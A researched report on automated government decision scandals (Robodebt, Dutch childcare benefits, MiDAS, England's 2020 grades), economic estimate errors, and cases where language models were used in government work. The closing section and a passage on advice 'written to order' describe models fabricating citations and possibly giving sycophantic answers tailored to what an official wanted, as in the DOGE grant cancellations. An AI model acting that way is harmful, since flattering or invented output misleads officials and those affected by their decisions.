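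Two official inquiries have since examined who misled whom. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared. It found that Marise Payne, the minister for human services, had been entitled to trust the proposal's assurance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, considered only whether six people had acted corruptly. It found that one senior official had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared the other four. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission attributed Morrison's failure to recognise the misleading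 advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that the result clears him of misleading the cabinet. The two verdicts are partly compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, but they divide the blame between the minister and his officials differently.

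More warnings followed once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly, and a year later she wrote to the head of the department. Public complaints grew from December 2016, five months after the online version went live. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but it did not apply the reasoning to other people's debts. Human Services also commissioned a report from the consultancy PwC but chose not to receive it when it was nearly finished. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful, and the department paid for the advice but left it in draft.

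The Ombudsman's investigation in 2017 could have ended the scheme but instead protected it. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process. The head of Social Services wrote to the Ombudsman that the scheme met legal requirements, without checking what advice his department held. The Ombudsman relied heavily on that letter and printed it with his report. Both departments then cited the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful, and in 2018 officials assured a new minister, Michael Keenan, that its legal basis was "sound". The department's own assurance had come back to the government as an apparently independent finding. The previous section described such a loop as a conjecture for AI advice, and in this case officials completed one without any AI.

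The scheme ended because recipients went to court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019 and Deanna Amato in June, and the government tried to avoid a ruling in both cases. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, gave an opinion on whether averaging was lawful. The responsible minister learned of the opinion five weeks later. On 19 November, five years after the first legal advice, he announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

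Robodebt was supposed to save $4.77 billion over its life. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, it saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind up, for a net loss of $565 million. That loss excludes most of the compensation. The government paid $112 million under a settlement in 2021, and in June 2026 the court approved another of up to $548.5 million, after the Royal Commission had uncovered documents the claimants had not seen. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* gives a total cost of more than $2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never owed.

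About 125,000 people have registered for the new settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments of $1,750 or $1,000 are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments only from mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Some of the harm cannot be remedied. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and it was confident that there were other such deaths.

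### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, which can cover most of the cost for a low-income family. From 2013 it scored each application with a risk model trained on past cases, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model did not determine whether a family had to repay anything, and the reviewing official could not see why a particular application had scored highly.

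One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, since the tax authority didn't need the information to judge risk. Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model could also create a feedback loop against foreign parents, like the one in predictive policing, but nobody outside the tax authority has been able to measure its effect.

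The selection would have done far less damage under a milder repayment rule. Suppose a family received €12,000 towards a childcare bill of €13,000 and had to pay the remaining €1,000 itself, but could prove only €700 of it. A proportionate rule would reclaim a few hundred euros at most. The tax authority reclaimed the full €12,000, which was 40 times the €300 gap. If officials suspected intent or gross negligence, they also refused the family a normal payment plan. For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, agreed that the law allowed nothing milder.

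The number of known victims kept growing as the government looked for them. Early estimates were around 26,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 eventually applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. It isn't clear how many of them the risk model had selected. Many instead came under suspicion because investigators distrusted a childcare agency and stopped the allowances of all its customers.

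Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one such group case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the same case in August 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament pursued the matter from 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law, although the law had not changed, and it later admitted that it had kept to that reading for too long. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and by 2022 the budget for redress had passed €5 billion. Reviewing the cases has taken years because officials must reconstruct each family's file.

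### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers', and where they differed, the agency could accuse, convict and bill a claimant without any staff member looking at the case. One of the system's methods closely resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly across the weeks of that quarter, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings.

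MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and the system treated a missing reply as fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000, plus interest.

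When the agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, it overturned 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. In total, it overturned about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Some of the claimants cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake, because the review considered only fraud. The lower rate for findings that involved staff suggests that human review helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a high error rate.

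Lawyers for the unemployed and judges who heard appeals noticed the pattern early. A group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year, after running the system for about two years. The state's auditor general criticised the system in 2016, and by 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. Claimants who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted damages. The state fought them until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could sue. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after the system's launch.

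### England's 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit a grade for each pupil and to rank all the pupils in each subject. Teachers tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model to bring the grades into line with earlier years. For each subject in each school, the model calculated what share of pupils should receive each grade:

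share = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. q is the share predicted for this year's class from its pupils' earlier exam results, p is the same prediction for the past classes, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils who have earlier results. Suppose 10% of a school's past pupils got an A, earlier results predict 14% for this year's class and 11% for the past ones, and r is 1. The model awards an A to 13%, or about four pupils in a class of 30. Those four are the pupils the teacher ranked highest, and the fifth gets a lower grade however good her own work was.

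Using a school's past results is a reasonable way to forecast its overall results, but it is a flawed way to grade one pupil, because an outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results could not get a grade that hardly anyone there had achieved before. The model also could not work with very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for those classes instead. Small classes are more common in private schools. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

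The A-level results, which decide university places, came out on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, most of them by one grade. Ofqual had received warnings. The Royal Statistical Society had offered expert help in April but would not accept the confidentiality terms, and a parliamentary committee had raised concerns about fairness in July. Scotland had used a similar approach, which lowered about 125,000 grades, but dropped it on 11 August after a week of protest. On 17 August the government let pupils in England keep their teachers' grades, or the model's grades where those were higher.

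The reversal also caused problems. The share of A-level entries with one of the two top grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, and universities had to find room for many more students than they had planned. Some pupils had already lost a university place. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and the top official in the education department lost his post. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that winning public trust for any such model would always have been extremely difficult. Ofqual had no option that was fair to everybody because no exams had taken place, whereas better evidence was available in the other three cases.

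### How long each error lasted

| Case | What happened if the person did nothing | What she could compare the result with | From launch to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | She got a debt | Old payslips, if she had kept them | 4 years 4 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | She had to repay the full allowance | Her own receipts, which officials often rejected | More than 6 years, from the risk model's launch to the 2019 ruling |
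| MiDAS | She became a fraudster on file | Old payslips, if she saw the questionnaire in time | About 2 years |
| Exam grades | She kept the lower grade | Her teacher's grade for the same exam | 4 days from publication |

The exam error was visible at once because hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning, and schools knew which grades they had submitted. Newspapers could calculate the share of lowered grades within hours. Robodebt's errors were harder to spot because its letters went out over years to people who did not know each other and had no correct figure to compare with the false one. The pupils also had the support of parents, teachers and members of parliament, and universities were about to fill their places, so the government had to act quickly. Benefit recipients were poorer, and ministers had spent years describing people like them as possible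 cheats.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the exam grades differ from the other three cases in timing, in who was affected, in the burden of proof and in the available comparison. The four are also well known because they became scandals. The table would not include an agency that found a similar error in its first month and quietly corrected it, or one whose error nobody has found yet.

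Slow detection only partly explains why correction took so long. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years, about two thirds of its total life. In the Netherlands, more than two and a half years passed between Palmen's memo and the Council of State's change of mind. Officials had the information they needed, but correction was delayed because acting on it would have meant admitting the mistake, refunding the money and giving up the promised savings.

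### From simple rules to AI advice

Most of the mathematics in these scandals was primitive, which complicates their use as a warning about AI. Robodebt and MiDAS divided a sum by a number of weeks. Ofqual's formula fits on one line. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and the harshest part of that scandal was a repayment rule that people wrote and judges upheld. Officials chose each of these methods and could have understood their flaws without technical training.

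A better adviser would probably not have prevented Robodebt, because the government already had good advice. One Social Services official set out the objections to income averaging in an email in January 2015, and the head of his department called it "excellent advice" when shown it at the inquiry years later. If a language model had given the same warning, Human Services could have deleted it just as easily. On this reading, Robodebt is a lesson about governments ignoring correct advice, which is a different problem from the worry that they will follow incorrect advice from AI.

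Still, several of the mechanisms do not depend on who or what made the error. The cabinet approved Robodebt based on a document from which officials had deliberately removed the crucial word. A model that condenses a long legal opinion into three bullet points could drop such a word by accident, and ministers would be in the same position. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals circulate with any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments document the assumptions and data behind their savings estimates. Both measures would work equally well for a proposal drafted by a model, since a reader could compare the summary with its source.

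Officials can seek advice written to order from an AI as well as from a lawyer, and AI may make the problem worse. When the Ombudsman began asking questions in 2017, a Social Services official asked a department lawyer for a new opinion. The Royal Commission found that the lawyer, under pressure, produced one that contradicted her own advice of 2014 and was wrong. Getting that opinion took some effort and left emails that the inquiry could read. A sycophantic model might supply a convenient argument within seconds, and an official who disliked the first answer could rephrase the question until she got one she liked. Unless the government keeps the prompts, an inquiry would see only the last answer. This is a conjecture based on how such models tend to behave and on what officials under pressure did in this case.

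In all four cases, the error also favored the agency. In Australia, averaging produced savings that the government had promised. Michigan's penalties went into a state fund that grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. The Dutch authority was under pressure to show results after a fraud scandal in 2013, and Ofqual had been told to prevent grade inflation. Errors that hurt the agency may be just as common but less visible, because they rarely lead to lawsuits. But an agency has little reason to look for a mistake that helps it meet its targets, and this would be as true of a model's forecast as of a formula. Governments seem to have learned unevenly from this. Australia later had trouble with an AI-assisted Deloitte review of its welfare penalties, while Amsterdam chose to test a fraud model in a small pilot first.

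The way these errors ended is the part of these cases that applies least to AI policy advice. Masterton and Amato could sue because the law determined the benefit each was owed, and someone with the right payslips could calculate it. Whether a Michigan claimant had committed fraud was also a question of fact. A minister who sets a rent ceiling using a bad forecast has usually broken no law, and no tenant is entitled to a ceiling based on a good one. A court can ask whether the minister had the power to set the ceiling and followed a proper procedure, but it will rarely decide whether her adviser's forecast of arrears was accurate. Without lawsuits, correction would depend on the government measuring the effects of its own policy and being willing to publish the results.

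## What happened when many governments relied on the same flawed economic estimate?

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments had to decide how quickly to reduce their budget deficits. They relied on economists' estimates of how much budget cuts would shrink the economy and how much high public debt would slow its growth. Researchers later found serious errors in both estimates, though they still disagree about the size of the first error. Highly respected human economists made these errors. Without AI, ministers would ask economists like these for advice, so their record is a fair standard for judging AI policy advice.

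### The fiscal multiplier

The fiscal multiplier is the fall in a country's output for each unit of budget cuts, with tax rises counted as cuts. If a government cuts €1 billion and output falls by €500 million, the multiplier is 0.5. Until 2009, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in crisis, estimated that the multiplier averaged 0.5 in developed countries, according to Heyer's *A review of the recent literature on fiscal multipliers*.

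Multipliers are hard to measure because the budget affects the economy and the economy affects the budget. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), the IMF's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, and his colleague Daniel Leigh tried to get around this by studying forecasting mistakes. A forecaster starts from the growth she would expect without any cuts, then subtracts the planned cuts times the multiplier she assumes. If the government carries out its plan and nothing else surprises her, then:

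actual growth − forecast growth = (assumed multiplier − true multiplier) × planned cuts

If a forecaster uses the right fiscal multiplier, the errors in her growth forecasts will be unrelated to the size of the budget cuts. If her multiplier is too low, growth will fall furthest below her forecasts in the countries that planned the largest cuts.

Blanchard and Leigh tested this on 26 European economies, using early-2010 forecasts of growth over 2010 and 2011. They fitted a straight line relating the errors in those forecasts to the planned cuts. The slope was −1.095, with a standard error of 0.255, according to the Dutch economic research bureau CPB, which later reproduced the result. For each extra percentage point of GDP in planned cuts, output was about 1.1% below the forecast. If the forecasters had assumed a multiplier of 0.5, the true one was around 1.5. The IMF revised its estimate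 to a range of 0.9 to 1.7.

For example, a country with an output of €200 billion might plan to cut €6 billion over two years. If its finance ministry assumes a multiplier of 0.5, it expects to lose €3 billion of output. If the multiplier is actually 1.5, the country loses €9 billion, so the forecast is wrong by €6 billion, or 3% of the economy. The cuts also reduce the deficit by less than expected, because in Europe each euro of lost output worsens the budget by 40 to 50 cents, mostly through lower tax revenue. At 50 cents, the ministry expects the deficit to shrink by €4.5 billion, but it shrinks by only €1.5 billion. To reach the original target, the ministry would have to cut €18 billion in total, three times the original plan. The error compounds because the shortfall creates pressure for further cuts, and a ministry that still assumes 0.5 will also underestimate how much output those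 cuts will lose.

Greece went through something similar on a larger scale. Its May 2010 rescue programme projected that output would be 5½% lower in 2012 than in 2009. The IMF's evaluation of the programme, *Greece* (2013), puts the actual fall at 17%, with unemployment at 25% instead of the projected 15%. The lenders largely kept their original growth projections until December 2011. The first cuts were too small to meet the deficit target, so the government added measures worth 10½% of GDP over four years. The multiplier was only one cause of the deeper slump, since Greek banks also lost 30% of their deposits and promised economic reforms stalled. A better forecast might not have led to gentler cuts. *Greece* argues that the country had to cut quickly because private investors had stopped lending to it and other governments would not lend more.

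A government that sought a second opinion would probably have received the same error. The IMF's *Fiscal Consolidation Plans and Growth Forecast Errors* (2012) shows the same pattern in forecasts by the European Commission, the OECD and a private firm, the Economist Intelligence Unit. In Britain, an economist at the research institute NIESR wrote in the New Statesman that NIESR, the Bank of England and the government's budget forecaster had all shared the IMF's view that cuts would slow growth significantly, but not disastrously. These organisations had their own staff and models, but they could all read the same pre-crisis research.

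### How large was the error?

Blanchard and Leigh still found a link between planned cuts and disappointing growth after accounting for other possible causes, such as the extra interest that investors demanded from risky countries. The European Commission replied within weeks after the IMF first published the finding in October 2012. Its main point, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012), was that economists should distinguish permanent cuts from temporary ones.

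The OECD offered a different explanation. *Lessons from OECD forecasts during and after the financial crisis*, by Lewis and Pain, found little evidence that underestimating the effect of cuts had contributed much to the OECD's errors during the recovery. OECD forecasters had repeatedly assumed that the euro crisis would ease, and *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* reported that growth was lower than forecast in countries where borrowing costs rose above the assumed level. The OECD also suggested that Blanchard and Leigh's result depended on including Greece. The two explanations are hard to separate because countries in financial trouble, like Greece, tended to face both high interest rates and deep cuts.

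Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*, object that Blanchard and Leigh used planned cuts, which governments often did not follow. For example, the cuts that the IMF expected in early 2009 were almost unrelated to what euro area governments had done by 2010. When Gros and colleagues put actual cuts into Blanchard and Leigh's data, the slope for 2010–11 shrank from −1.10 to −0.73. They then used the European Commission's forecasts to estimate the true multiplier directly, and got 0.77 for the European Union and 0.63 for the euro area in 2010–11. They concluded that the data do not support the claim that austerity did large, unforeseen damage.

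Yet the same calculations put the gap between the true and the assumed multiplier at 1.18 for the EU and 1.39 for the euro area, at least as large as Blanchard and Leigh's. A true multiplier of 0.63 in the euro area is consistent with a gap of 1.39 only if forecasters assumed a multiplier of about −0.76, meaning they expected cuts to make the economy grow. Some economists did argue this at the time, but most forecasters did not, so the estimate of 0.63 may well be too low. The gap was what mattered to a minister in 2010, because it determined how far growth would fall short of the forecast, and the two studies largely agree on its size in that period.

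The error also seems to have been temporary. CPB found slopes close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15, and Gros and colleagues found a clear mismatch only in the crisis years. Either the multiplier fell again or the forecasters learned from the error. The estimate had thus worked tolerably well in normal times but failed in the crisis, when governments were making their largest cuts.

### The 90% debt threshold

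The other estimate concerned public debt. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) grouped about two centuries of data from 44 countries by the ratio of debt to GDP. They found little relationship between debt and growth when the ratio was below 90%, but above that level median growth was one percentage point lower, and the difference in average growth was considerably larger. In 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was 60–90% of GDP and −0.1% when it was higher.

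Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried repeatedly to reproduce these figures and failed. One of his professors, Robert Pollin, at first assumed the student was wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). The data Reinhart and Rogoff had put online did not show exactly which years and methods they had used. In early April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, and eleven days later he, Pollin and Michael Ash posted a critique.

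The final version of *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) identifies three main problems with Reinhart and Rogoff's estimate. The formula for the average stopped five rows too early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also excluded the first years after the war for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt and grew by about 3% a year or more on average. Reinhart and Rogoff also gave every country the same weight, however many years it had spent with debt above 90% of GDP. New Zealand had only one such year left, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

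Someone had also copied New Zealand's figure as −7.9 instead of −7.6. The published result was then the simple average of seven numbers, for Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 ≈ −0.1

Without New Zealand, the average of the other six is 1.2.

| How the average is calculated | Growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
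|---|---|
| All available data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| With the formula error only | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years only | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| With all three | 0.0% |
| With all three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

The formula error is the best-known problem, but on its own it lowers the result by only 0.3 points, as does each of the other two choices. Together the three lower it by 2.2 points, because excluding the earlier years left New Zealand with a single terrible year, and the weighting then made that year a seventh of the total. A reviewer who tested each problem separately could reasonably have called each one minor.

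Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error on the day they received the critique, calling it "sobering" in a statement reproduced in INET's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*. They rejected the other charges. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (2013), Rogoff defends equal country weights as normal practice that keeps one country's peculiarities from dominating the result. He says they had left out post-war data they still had doubts about. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 consecutive British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand, since growth in one year is related to growth in the next.

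In *Reinhart and Rogoff*, a reply to their critics, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) add that they had always preferred the median. Their longer 2012 paper had already put average growth at 2.3% for countries with debt above 90%, almost the same as the critics' 2.2%. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013), their formal correction, gives an average of 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical series they use for New Zealand. The median is 1.9% or 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for countries with debt of 60–90%.

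So growth was still somewhat lower above 90%, but the sudden collapse had disappeared. *The 90% Public Debt Threshold*, a later statistical test of the released data, found no threshold at 90% but did find weaker growth at fairly moderate debt levels. None of these averages shows that debt causes slow growth, since a recession also increases debt by lowering tax revenue. Quartz's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* found no evidence in the same data that high debt slows growth. Reinhart and Rogoff answered that they had been careful to write of "association" and not "causality", according to Slate's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond* (2013).

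### Did the paper change policy or justify it?

Politicians were less careful. The 2013 budget plan by Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, cited the paper as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP significantly harms growth. It offered no other evidence for this claim, and the House of Representatives passed it. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's top economic official, also often cited the paper. Pollin, writing for the LSE, calls it an important intellectual support for austerity. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who thought it might have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper.

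Rogoff replies that the word "austerity" does not appear in the paper and that he and Reinhart had recommended writing off part of the weaker euro countries' debt. They never advised Ryan, and President Obama's economic advisers also drew on their work.

Citations can't settle this dispute, because a politician who already wants to cut spending will look for research that supports him. The paper probably made little difference in Greece, where the government had run out of lenders and the rescue programme began in the same month that the journal published the paper. The New Statesman article attributes Britain's cuts partly to a different theory, that cuts could raise demand. In Ryan's case the paper looks more like a justification than a cause. Still, a precise number from famous economists can make a policy harder to oppose, even if the politician would have chosen it anyway. Herndon and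 colleagues say their critique took this argument away from supporters of austerity, but they do not identify a budget that changed as a result. CPB says Blanchard and Leigh's findings clearly influenced the debate but only "possibly" influenced what some governments did.

### What it would take to catch an AI system's error

Economists could detect the multiplier error because the IMF publishes numerical growth forecasts for each country and keeps the old editions. One country's result would not have been enough, because a collapse like Greece's had many possible causes. Blanchard and Leigh exposed the error only by comparing many countries that had planned cuts of different sizes, more than two years after the first of those forecasts.

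The equivalent for an AI system would be a dated record of its numerical predictions and the model version that made them. A warning that cuts "may weigh on growth" would not help, because almost any outcome is consistent with it. One finance ministry makes too few large budget decisions to reveal a pattern, so several governments would have to pool their records, but at present they tend to keep such advice confidential.

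The debt error could have come to light much sooner. The economist Dean Baker asked Reinhart for the data in 2010 and got no answer, which Rogoff attributes to the insulting tone of Baker's email. Rogoff also notes that the journal did not then require published data for such short papers. The error therefore went uncorrected for three years, although outsiders needed less than two weeks to document it once they had the spreadsheet.

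The equivalent of that spreadsheet for an AI recommendation would be the prompt, the documents the model read, and any program it wrote to calculate its figures. The program matters most because, unlike the model, it should produce the same number each time it runs on the same data, and a student can check it for missing rows. Another AI system could help with such checks, perhaps within minutes. It could not settle the argument about weights, which is a matter of judgement, but it could show a minister that her result depends on one year in New Zealand. Outsiders can't begin such checks on the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, because the government has published neither the name of the underlying model nor the list of approved sources.

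An AI adviser can be worth consulting even if it makes shared errors, as these experts did. A language model in the spring of 2010 would probably also have assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, because it would have learned from research that used that figure. But the human advisers had the advantage of working in a profession where others could gain a reputation by proving them wrong, and where the IMF's chief economist could publish evidence of his own institution's mistake. A confidential AI recommendation has no such critics unless the government that receives it appoints them.

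## What has already gone wrong when governments used language models?

People outside the government found most of the known errors in AI-assisted government documents by looking for them. Some errors appeared only in drafts, others reached published reports, and a few contributed to decisions about grants, contracts or who could attend a football match. In some cases users admitted using AI, and in others files prove it. Elsewhere critics infer it from the type of mistake, which is less reliable because people also cite nonexistent studies without using AI.

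### Caught in a draft

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. It proposed several bodies, including a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for AI. Two weeks later the news outlet News24 reported that some of the draft's sources were fictitious. According to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, at least 6 of the 67 academic citations were fictitious. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed that they had never published the cited articles.

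The cabinet had approved South Africa's draft AI policy before it was published. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, announced its withdrawal on 26 April and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had used an AI tool without verifying the references, so AI use is an inference, though one the minister shares. Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) takes its title from his later explanation. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the policy was not formally withdrawn until 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end.

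The main harm so far has been delay. The department first aimed to publish a new draft in January 2027, but Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026) puts publication at least two months later. In November the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Nobody has shown that the proposals were bad, and an AI ombudsperson, for example, may be a good idea even though the article cited as recommending one doesn't exist. But the false references show that nobody had opened those sources, which is a reason to doubt how carefully anyone checked the rest.

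### Published as finished advice

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers. The consultancy Deloitte had produced the review for about US$290,000. A researcher found that it contained references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The judgment was in Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare system. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model from OpenAI, and it refunded part of the fee.

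A second Deloitte report, for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, advised the health department on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The 526-page report cost nearly C$1.6 million. About six months after its release in May 2025, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the report cited invented papers and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations".

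Also in May 2025, a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children, intended as the basis for a national strategy. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software inserts, so someone had used an OpenAI product for at least part of the reference list. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government corrected the report without admitting any use of AI.

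Deloitte and the US health department both insisted that their conclusions still stood. That can be true if the authors reached their conclusions on other grounds and looked for references afterwards, but then the references were never the reason to believe those conclusions. The defence is weakest in Newfoundland, where the Independent found that the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from the made-up papers. A ministry that receives such a report could delete every false source and check which recommendations still follow from the rest.

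### Acted upon

The US Department of Health and Human Services used false references to support conditions for receiving money. In June 2026 it cancelled funding for more than 50 programmes that taught young people how to prevent pregnancy and infections, according to Education Week (2026). It also issued new rules requiring applicants for future grants from the same $101 million programme to teach "body literacy", defined as understanding how the body works when healthy. The notices cited seven articles in support. A lawyer for the organisations that sued could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and three resembled articles in other journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that one of the real articles was about infections among adults with several partners, although the department had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

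Judge Christopher Cooper provisionally blocked the new rules on 19 August. In his opinion in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was describing how the references look and did not find that the department had used AI. Nobody has produced a prompt or a file that would prove it did.

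The judge's decision also did not depend on the citations, which take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion. He found the policy probably unlawful because its terms were vague, it ran against the evidence and the department had not explained why it changed course. He also declined to restore the grants the department had already cancelled. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) puts the missing studies at the centre of the ruling, so a reader could easily come away with a different impression.

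Crosscheck points out that the false references appeared where the law demanded evidence. Congress reserves three quarters of the money for programmes already proven to work, and the department conceded that there were hardly any standards for teaching body literacy. Much of the policy dates from a July 2025 notice, a year before the citations. If AI did produce the citations, it probably supplied support for a decision officials had already made.

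The evidence is far better for the humanities grants that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled in April 2025, because a court obtained the ChatGPT prompt. They cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) found the cancellations unconstitutional and describes how two DOGE employees chose the grants. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and the Endowment's staff had rated how closely each grant was related to it. One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, then used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants that the Endowment's staff had marked as unrelated. For each grant, he pasted in a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He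 required an answer that began with yes or no and stayed under 120 characters.

This design had three faults. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The words "at all" made the question so broad that almost any project about people could get a yes. And ChatGPT received only the summary, not the application. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, for the recovery of ancient Jewish texts attributed to Moses, and for a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred which answer Fox wanted and gave it, which would be sycophancy. That is possible, but the loaded question alone could explain many of these answers.

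ChatGPT probably affected the outcome less than the absurd examples suggest. DOGE also used keyword searches and the staff's own ratings, and it spared only about 40 of the grants made under President Biden. Michael McDonald, the Endowment's acting chairman, asked DOGE to keep the grants whose listed rationale showed no connection to DEI, but the two employees refused. Their refusal suggests that DOGE used ChatGPT mostly to justify cancellations, much as politicians may have used the 90% debt threshold to justify budget cuts they already wanted.

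The cancellation letters went out under McDonald's name, but he did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He had a spreadsheet of its answers without the prompt, so he could see that some made no sense but not why. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends that officials who review a model's output also see the prompts behind it. The court was also slow to learn that ChatGPT had been used. The government first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced about 3,700 more only after the judge ordered it to. In June 2026, about fifteen months after the cancellations, the Endowment offered to reinstate the grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026).

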